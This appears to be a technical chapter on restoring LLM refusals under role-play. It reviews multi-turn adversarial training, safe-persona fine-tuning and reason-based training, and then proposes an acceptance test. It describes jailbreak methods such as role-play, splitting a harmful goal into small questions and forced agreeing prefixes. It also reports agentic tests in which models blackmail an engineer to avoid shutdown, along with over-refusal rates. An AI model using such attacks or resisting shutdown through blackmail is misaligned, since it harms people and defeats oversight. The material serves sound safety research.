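They also checked whether the models could still play characters, which the other repair studies did not. On CharacterEval, a Chinese role-playing benchmark, Qwen's score for staying consistent with a character fell from 2.83 to 2.82 and Llama's from 2.69 to 2.63. This suggests that a model can resist harmful requests in a role without losing much of its ability to do ordinary role-play. However, the benchmark measures how well a model plays a character, so a model that started refusing murder mysteries might still score well.

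The consistency loss also assumes that the model refuses properly without a persona. That assumption is reasonable for a model like the household assistant, whose direct refusals barely changed. If training has weakened direct refusals too, the answers without a persona are a poor guide, and the developer should restore those refusals first. The tests put the persona and the request in a single message, so they don't show whether the repair would last through a conversation.

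### Training on how a conversation ends

A reply can be harmless by itself and still lead to trouble later. Suppose a child asks Albert which cupboards the family has opened this week. Listing them doesn't reveal where the birthday present is hidden, but the child may then need only a few more questions to find it. Safety training based only on the final answer would miss the mistake in the earlier reply.

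*MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models to resist harmful requests spread over several turns. One model plays a user who tries to get harmful content from the model being repaired, over as many as five turns. Its attacks include role-play, breaking a harmful goal into smaller questions, and reversing the stated purpose of a request. After each of three rounds of conversations, the researchers train both models, so that the attacker improves along with the defender.

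To judge a reply, the researchers generate an alternative at the same point, continue the conversation from both and score the two endings for safety and helpfulness. If s is the conversation so far, r and r′ are the two replies, and R and R′ are the scores of their endings, training lowers

{ (1/η) [ log( π(r | s) / π₀(r | s) ) − log( π(r′ | s) / π₀(r′ | s) ) ] − (R − R′) }²,

where π₀ is the model before this round and η is a constant. In an invented example, Albert's cautious reply leads to an ending that scores 0.9, and his list of cupboards leads to one that scores 0.3. With η set to 1, the loss is lowest when the cautious reply has become e^0.6, or about 1.8, times as likely relative to the list as it was before.

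The table shows results after the third round. Lower numbers are safer, and the three attacker rows give ASRs.

| Test | Zephyr-7B, before | After | Llama-2-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained attacker, multi-turn | 74.5% | 23.5% | 50.5% | 24.0% |
| CoSafe, multi-turn | 41.2% | 18.8% | 39.4% | 15.4% |
| BeaverTails, single-turn | 24.5% | 11.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| ActorAttack, new multi-turn attack | 43.5% | 12.5% | – | – |
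| RedQueen, new multi-turn attack | 57.5% | 19.5% | – | – |

The last two rows are the most useful for judging the repair, because their attacks come from methods that Guo and colleagues did not use in training. The improvement clearly extended beyond the attacker used to train Zephyr. It's less clear that it would extend to new characters, since role-play was one of the training attacks and the paper doesn't report its results separately. Five turns are also far fewer than the 100-plus rounds in the persona experiments described earlier.

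General ability changed little. Zephyr's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 78.35 to 77.45, and Llama's fell from 71.39 to 70.21. The paper's text reports that over-refusal rose by 5.62%, but a results table shows an improvement on the same benchmark. The method used about a fifth more tokens than training only on the last turn, because the researchers had to generate the extra endings.

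Of these methods, this one best fits a failure that builds up over a conversation. A developer could use it on Albert by having the attacker talk to him while he plays his role, and by including plenty of harmless conversations in the training. But if the earlier tests show that Albert complies on the first turn, single-turn training would take fewer resources and might be enough.

### Training the model to be a safe character

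In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to *be* a character with good values. Qwen3-Max wrote a description of a kind, honest and capable person, then answered personality and values questionnaires as that character, with 609 questions in total.

They chose questionnaires because the answers reveal a lot about who is speaking. If R is a role, Q a question and A an answer, then

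P(R | Q, A) = P(A | Q, R) × P(R) / P(A | Q).

An answer is strong evidence for a character if that character would often give it and most others would not. Nearly any character would say that Paris is the capital of France, so a model learns little about the character from that answer. It learns much more from an answer about whether to return a lost wallet.

Training on questionnaires alone might teach the model only to fill in questionnaires. The researchers therefore had Qwen3-Max turn the questions into everyday situations that tested the same traits, and checked that the new answers still fitted the character. They added 240 harmful requests with refusals in the character's voice and fine-tuned six models on the result. The training text did not include the character description.

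The comparison models were trained on ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 requests, with almost exactly the same total number of tokens. The table shows five of the six models. ASR is averaged over five benchmarks, and the last two columns show how many harmless questions each model answered in full.

| Model | ASR, before | ASR, plain refusals | ASR, safe role | Harmless answered, plain refusals | Harmless answered, safe role |
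|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 73.6% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 24.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 65.8% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, base | 55.6% | 14.1% | 14.4% | 24.0% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Instruct | 24.1% | 20.6% | 21.9% | 26.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, Instruct | 7.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 56.8% | 66.4% |

Most of these results come from base models, which were being taught safety for the first time. The two Instruct models are closer to a finished assistant that a developer needs to repair, and in both, plain refusals produced a lower ASR than the safe role.

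The safe role caused less over-refusal in all five models, but the rate still looks high. After safe-role training, Llama fully answered only 54% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Pang and colleagues say the original models complied with most such questions but give no figures, so the size of the drop is unknown.

The safe role had a clearer advantage when the researchers forced each answer to begin with words of agreement. This tests whether a model's safety depends on opening with a refusal. Under this attack, the ASR was 42.6% for the base Llama trained on plain refusals and 16.5% for the one trained on the safe role. Qwen3 4B Instruct also did better with the safe role, but Qwen2.5 3B Instruct's ASR rose to 28.6%, from 22.5% before any extra training.

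Training worked better than describing the character in a prompt, as it did in the experiments Lambert describes. For LRC-4B, the sixth model, the prompt lowered the average ASR from 37.2% to 33.0%, while training lowered it to 18.8%.

Some test requests involved types of harm absent from training, and the safe role generally carried over to them better than plain refusals did. The benchmarks also included role-play jailbreaks, but the paper reports no separate results for them and no multi-turn tests. The questionnaire method may be the most useful part for Albert. A developer could give the butler values as well as a manner of speaking by having him answer questions about honesty, loyalty and harm, instead of replacing him with a generic good person. The researchers did not test this on an existing character.

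### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's work on its Claude models, examples of good behaviour helped much more when they included the reasons for it. The study used situations where a model acting as an agent could do something seriously wrong to reach its goal, such as blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. These tests measure harmful actions, not refusals, but they raise the same question of whether safety training carries over to new settings.

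The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in situations much like the tests. The rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers using extra instructions that led the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. Training on the best version of these answers lowered the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data lowered it to about 1%.

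A much smaller dataset gave about the same result. It contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. The model never had to act in these conversations, so they looked quite different from the tests. In the most important step of making them, Claude reread each answer beside the relevant part of its *constitution* (Anthropic's statement of the principles it wants Claude to follow) and rewrote the answer to fit. Without this rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%.

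Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In their largest experiment of this kind, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues had similar success with value reflections in pretraining.

Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which bears directly on characters like Albert. The researchers think the model had partly left behind the character shaped by safety training. If they are right, a developer should include training examples in which the model keeps its values under other names. Stories about well-behaved AIs might also help, since they show characters other than Claude behaving well.

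Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat. Adding descriptions of software tools to that training substantially reduced harmful actions by agents, even though the requests didn't require the tools. A developer whose butler will order groceries or unlock doors could add tool descriptions to his safety examples.

The study also shows that a repair can look more effective than it is when the test resembles the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations similar to the blackmail test and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on situations like the blackmail test.

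The lesson for developers repairing refusals is to write refusals that give a reason in the character's own terms. Albert might say that he won't reveal the hiding place because the parents trusted him with it and the surprise is part of the gift. The evidence is indirect, because Kutasov and colleagues did not report refusal rates or over-refusal for these datasets and studied only Anthropic's models.

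### An acceptance test for the repair

Before repairing the model, the developer should set aside some characters, conversations and types of harmful request for the final test, and use none of them in the repair. Albert's developer needs other characters even if the product has only one, because users can ask Albert to pretend to be someone else. The test characters should include kind ones, flatterers and villains, since earlier experiments found large differences between them.

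The final test repeats all four cells of the original comparison and adds a row for the repaired model. Direct requests should get as many attempts as the role-play conversations. The developer also needs harmless role-play requests to check that the model can still write fiction. The following results are invented.

| Model | Direct, refused all ten times | Role-play, characters used in repair | Role-play, new characters | Harmless role-play refused |
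|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 66% | 80% | 80% | 4% |
| After Albert's dialogues | 54% | 40% | 46% | 3% |
| Repair A | 67% | 84% | 49% | 5% |
| Repair B | 93% | 96% | 94% | 41% |
| Repair C | 68% | 82% | 79% | 6% |

Repair A taught the model to refuse when playing the characters it practised, but it rarely refuses otherwise. Repair B has the best refusal rates, but the model also declines two-fifths of harmless role-play, so most people who want a story would find it useless. Repair C is the only one worth considering for release.

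Even for repair C, the test doesn't prove that refusal has recovered. With 200 requests per cell, the 95% interval for the difference between 79% and 80% runs from about 9 points worse to 7 points better, if we treat the samples as independent. A developer who will accept a shortfall of at most 5 points would need about 780 requests per cell to rule out a larger one, assuming the measured difference stays at 1 point. Comparing the two models' results on each request, as described earlier, would usually reduce that number.

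Testing more requests can't make up for testing too few characters, because an average over only five new characters could depend heavily on one of them. In the bootstrap described earlier, the developer should resample whole characters along with their requests. The developer should report both the average and the worst character's result, because the average can hide a character who never refuses if the others always do.

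The harmless set should contain requests that an overcautious model might refuse, such as a villain's threatening speech or a murder mystery with no usable instructions. It should also contain innocent counterparts to the harmful requests, like the earlier question about wrapping paper. Some of these requests should come late in long conversations, where Luz de Araujo and colleagues sometimes saw more over-refusal. People or a judge model should record whether each reply answered the request, stayed in character and avoided harmful content.

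An adaptive tester has to search the repaired model for weaknesses from scratch. Replaying the conversations that defeated the weakened model would make the repair look better than it is, as explained earlier. The tester should also use at least one attack method that was not part of the repair, as Guo and colleagues did with ActorAttack and RedQueen.

The same test works for a repair that doesn't change the weights, such as activation capping, as long as the cap is also on during the harmless role-play. The developer should write down the limits for every column before seeing any results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to try several repairs and then decide that the best one was good enough. If the developer compares many repairs on the same requests, the chosen one needs a final test on requests that weren't used to choose it.
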